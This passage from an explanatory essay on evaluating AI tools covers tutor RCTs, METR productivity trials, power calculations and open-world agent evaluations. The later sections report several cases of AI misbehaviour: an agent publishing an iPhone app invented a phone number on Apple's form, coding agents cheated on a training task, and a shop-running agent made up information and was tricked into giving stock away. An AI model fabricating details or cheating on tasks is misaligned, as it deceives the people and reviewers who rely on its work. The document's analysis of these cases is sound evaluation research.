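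The third trial took place at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, before the university offered its AI study assistant to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomly chose half of 30 instructors to add the assistant, based on GPT-4o, to their course pages. Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in sections without it. Across all 2,379 students, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the assistant, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

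| Place | Assigned by lottery | Use of the AI | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 48 classrooms | 69% of students had at least 12 hours | +0.26 on a maths test |
| Tennessee | 53 year groups | Median student messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a maths test |
| Maryland | 30 instructors | About 15% of students ever used it | −0.37 on final grades, same-course sections |

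It is hard to believe that using the assistant caused the Maryland loss. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that hardly any students used it. If 15% of students used it and only they were affected, each would have to lose 0.37/0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations, which would take an average student to the bottom 1%. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards answers, so for most students it wasn't acting as a tutor.

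Instructors may have taught differently once they had the assistant, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance. With about 79 students per instructor, and a correlation of 0.1 between the grades of students who share one, the 2,379 students provide only about as much statistical information as 270 independent students. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that adding such an assistant to a course page doesn't produce large gains, but weak evidence that using one does harm.

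*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), a larger trial, points the other way. It covers 7,200 students in 55 science and technology classes. Instructors built AI tools for their own courses with the researchers' help and adjusted them as students responded, rather than all using the same tool.

### Why testing the tutor would not have predicted this

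An evaluator could have given all these tutors a maths exam beforehand. To see what the score would have left out, split a tutor's average effect into two parts:

average effect = (share who use it × effect on users) + (share who don't × effect on non-users)

An exam doesn't measure how many students will use the tutor, or how it will affect non-users, who may lose out if their teacher relies on the tutor to answer questions. Even for users, correct answers are only part of what matters, because a student who makes a mistake and doesn't ask for help gets no benefit from the tutor's knowledge.

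A knowledgeable AI tutor can even harm students' learning. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams they took without it. A version of GPT-4 limited to giving guidance avoided the harm. Both versions had the same knowledge, so testing that knowledge could not have shown which one was safe for students.

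The three trials in the table used different models. An exam might have ranked those models in the same order as the trials did, but that would have been largely luck, because the trials also differed in the students' ages, the lessons and what the comparison group did. No exam score marks the point below which a tutor starts to do harm.

*StudentBench* (2026) scores AI tutors by what their students learn. It randomly assigned people to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. This tests teaching much better than giving the tutor an exam. But the study provided the tutoring, so it can't show how many students would seek help from the same tutor during an ordinary school day.

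### What people believe about their own gains

People may not know whether AI helped them, so asking them may mislead, even though it would cost less than a trial. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 real tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

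That result is now out of date as a measure of AI tools. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported early estimates in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, although both margins of error included no effect. METR thought these figures understated the benefit, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. As a tool becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to go without it in a trial. The gap between the programmers' beliefs and their measured times in the first trial is still a good reason not to rely on users' impressions.

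### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a developer wants to test whether an adviser raises profits by 0.1 standard deviations. Half the owners get the adviser, and each group (or arm) has n owners. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations.

At the 5% level, a result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a real effect to pass that mark 80% of the time, which researchers call 80% power, it must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. Therefore

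0.1 = 2.80 × √(2/n), which gives n = 2 × 2.80² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people per arm.

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. By the same formula, the Kenyan trial, with about 320 owners per arm, could reliably detect only an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations or more. Researchers can detect smaller effects than the formula implies by adjusting for each owner's earlier profits, but the trial's null result is still consistent with a modest average benefit.

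Assigning whole classrooms takes many more students, because classmates tend to do well or badly together. With 37 students per class, as in Sierra Leone, and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates' scores, the trial would need about 7,200 students per arm, or 195 classrooms. Adjusting for earlier scores would reduce that number too.

The Sierra Leone trial had 24 classrooms per arm and estimated a gain of 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. That interval implies a standard error of about 0.12, so only an estimate above roughly 0.23 could have been significant. If the true gain were 0.1, any significant positive estimate would have been more than double the true gain. The tutor probably helped, but the true gain could easily be smaller than 0.26.

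These numbers also show why nobody can judge a single piece of advice by its result. If an adviser raises profits by 0.1 standard deviations and profits are normally distributed, an owner with the adviser will earn more than an otherwise similar owner without it only about 53% of the time. So a shop owner who follows the advice and has a good year has learned almost nothing about the adviser.

### Slow results about a moving target

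Trials also take a long time. The Tennessee trial lasted two school years. The Sierra Leone trial was unusually quick. Researchers finished collecting data on 10 December 2025, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials in advance. The technical report is dated 15 May 2026, and *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) announced the results on 9 June.

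Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro about two-thirds of the way through the trial, and students switched to the new model. Google and Fab AI defend this by saying any classroom would do the same. That seems reasonable for a school deciding whether to use Gemini at all, but the 0.26 doesn't measure the effect of either version alone. *StudentBench* handles new models more neatly, by adding them to the study as they come out and assigning students among the available models.

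An effect also depends on who uses the AI and where. In Sierra Leone, students gained 0.195 more for each additional standard deviation of maths skill at the start. If the relationship is linear, a student one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06, and a student one above gained about 0.45. A school with mostly struggling students should therefore expect less than the average gain of 0.26.

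### One long task in a real setting

Some evaluators study a single task closely instead of using averages. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call this an open-world evaluation in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. An AI agent typically works with real websites, customers or services on a task that would take a person days or weeks. People can step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. Afterwards, the evaluators read the agent's logs in detail instead of relying on one overall score.

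One example they survey closely resembles the shop owner's problem. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with real stock, customers and money. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the agent lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, made-up information and excessive discounts. A later version reportedly made a profit each week, but journalists from the *Wall Street Journal* still tricked it into giving all its products away. Andon Labs has since put another agent in charge of a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease.

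One argument for this method is that benchmarks can overstate or understate what an agent can do. A developer can train a model on any task that is precise enough to grade automatically, so a high score may not carry over to messier work. An agent may also score low because it got stuck on a CAPTCHA, even if it could have done the job. Long tasks are also too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. In one surveyed project, using Claude agents to build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, cost about $20,000.

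Kapoor and colleagues are mainly interested in early warning. If an agent can do a task today at great expense and with a little help, many people may soon be able to get it done cheaply. For that purpose, an agent's best performance is more informative than its average.

### An agent publishes an app

For their own first case, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They chose this task because the hard part is the paperwork. A developer has to obtain certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and wait for a reviewer's decision.

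The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in software called OpenClaw that let it use a computer for days at a time. It had a virtual Mac, an email account and the developer accounts it needed. The team spent about eight hours on setup and did two practice runs that stopped before the submission to Apple. They told the agent that it was being evaluated and that they would count unnecessary requests for help.

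In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed the forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times. Four of these were because of a crash in OpenClaw or Apple's rules, such as its block on automated clicks on some security prompts. The agent caused the fifth by failing to find login details that the team had already given it. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to poor tracking of the state of a long task. That is a basic failure for a world model, since an agent that loses track of the present state has little chance of predicting the next one correctly.

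More worryingly, according to the logs, the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form required one, instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, so a test that recorded only success or failure would have missed the fake number. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing, and the picture in its App Store listing had obvious formatting errors.

The project cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to save money, it changed how it ran these checks and cut their cost from $35 an hour to $3.

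The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing their results, because spammers could use the same method to submit thousands of apps. Apple's reviewers raised no objections to the app, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would respond to a rejection.

### Objections and replies

A single run gives little information about how often an agent would succeed. After one success in one attempt, a true success rate as low as 5% is still compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such a success shows what an agent can do but not how reliably it does it, and they recommend reporting success rates at a given budget where evaluators can afford more runs.

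Whether that reply is good enough depends on the decision. If each attempt cost $25 to build and submit and only one in 20 succeeded, a spammer would pay about $500 per published app, which might still be worth it. So a single success gives Apple reason to act. But a shop owner choosing an agent to run a branch needs to know how often it fails, and one good run is very little evidence of that.

Open-world evaluations also lack standardisation. Two teams that set the same task may give their agents different tools and different amounts of help, and the websites the agents use change over time. Kapoor and colleagues reply that standardisation is part of what makes benchmarks unrealistic, so they accept less of it. They don't think these evaluations should rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two different agents do. This is a significant concession, because many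 people want evaluations to help them choose between models.

Human help also makes it hard to tell what the agent achieved by itself. In another project that Kapoor and colleagues survey, two coding agents cheated and failed when they worked alone on training a small AI model to act as a general-purpose computer. One of them succeeded when people guided it. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how anyone steps in. They admit that blaming the crash on OpenClaw instead of the agent was a judgement call.

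The logs of a long task may run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), too many for anyone to read in full. The team didn't notice the invented phone number until a later review. It published its logs so that outsiders can look for things it missed, and it suggests having a second AI agent watch the first as it works.

Their decision to tell the agent about the evaluation is harder to defend. They argue that an agent that completes a task has shown it can, whether or not it knew about the test. That reasoning is sound for judging whether the agent can publish an app. But they acknowledge that counting requests for help may have encouraged the agent to invent the phone number, so the run is poor evidence of how honestly it would behave for an ordinary customer.
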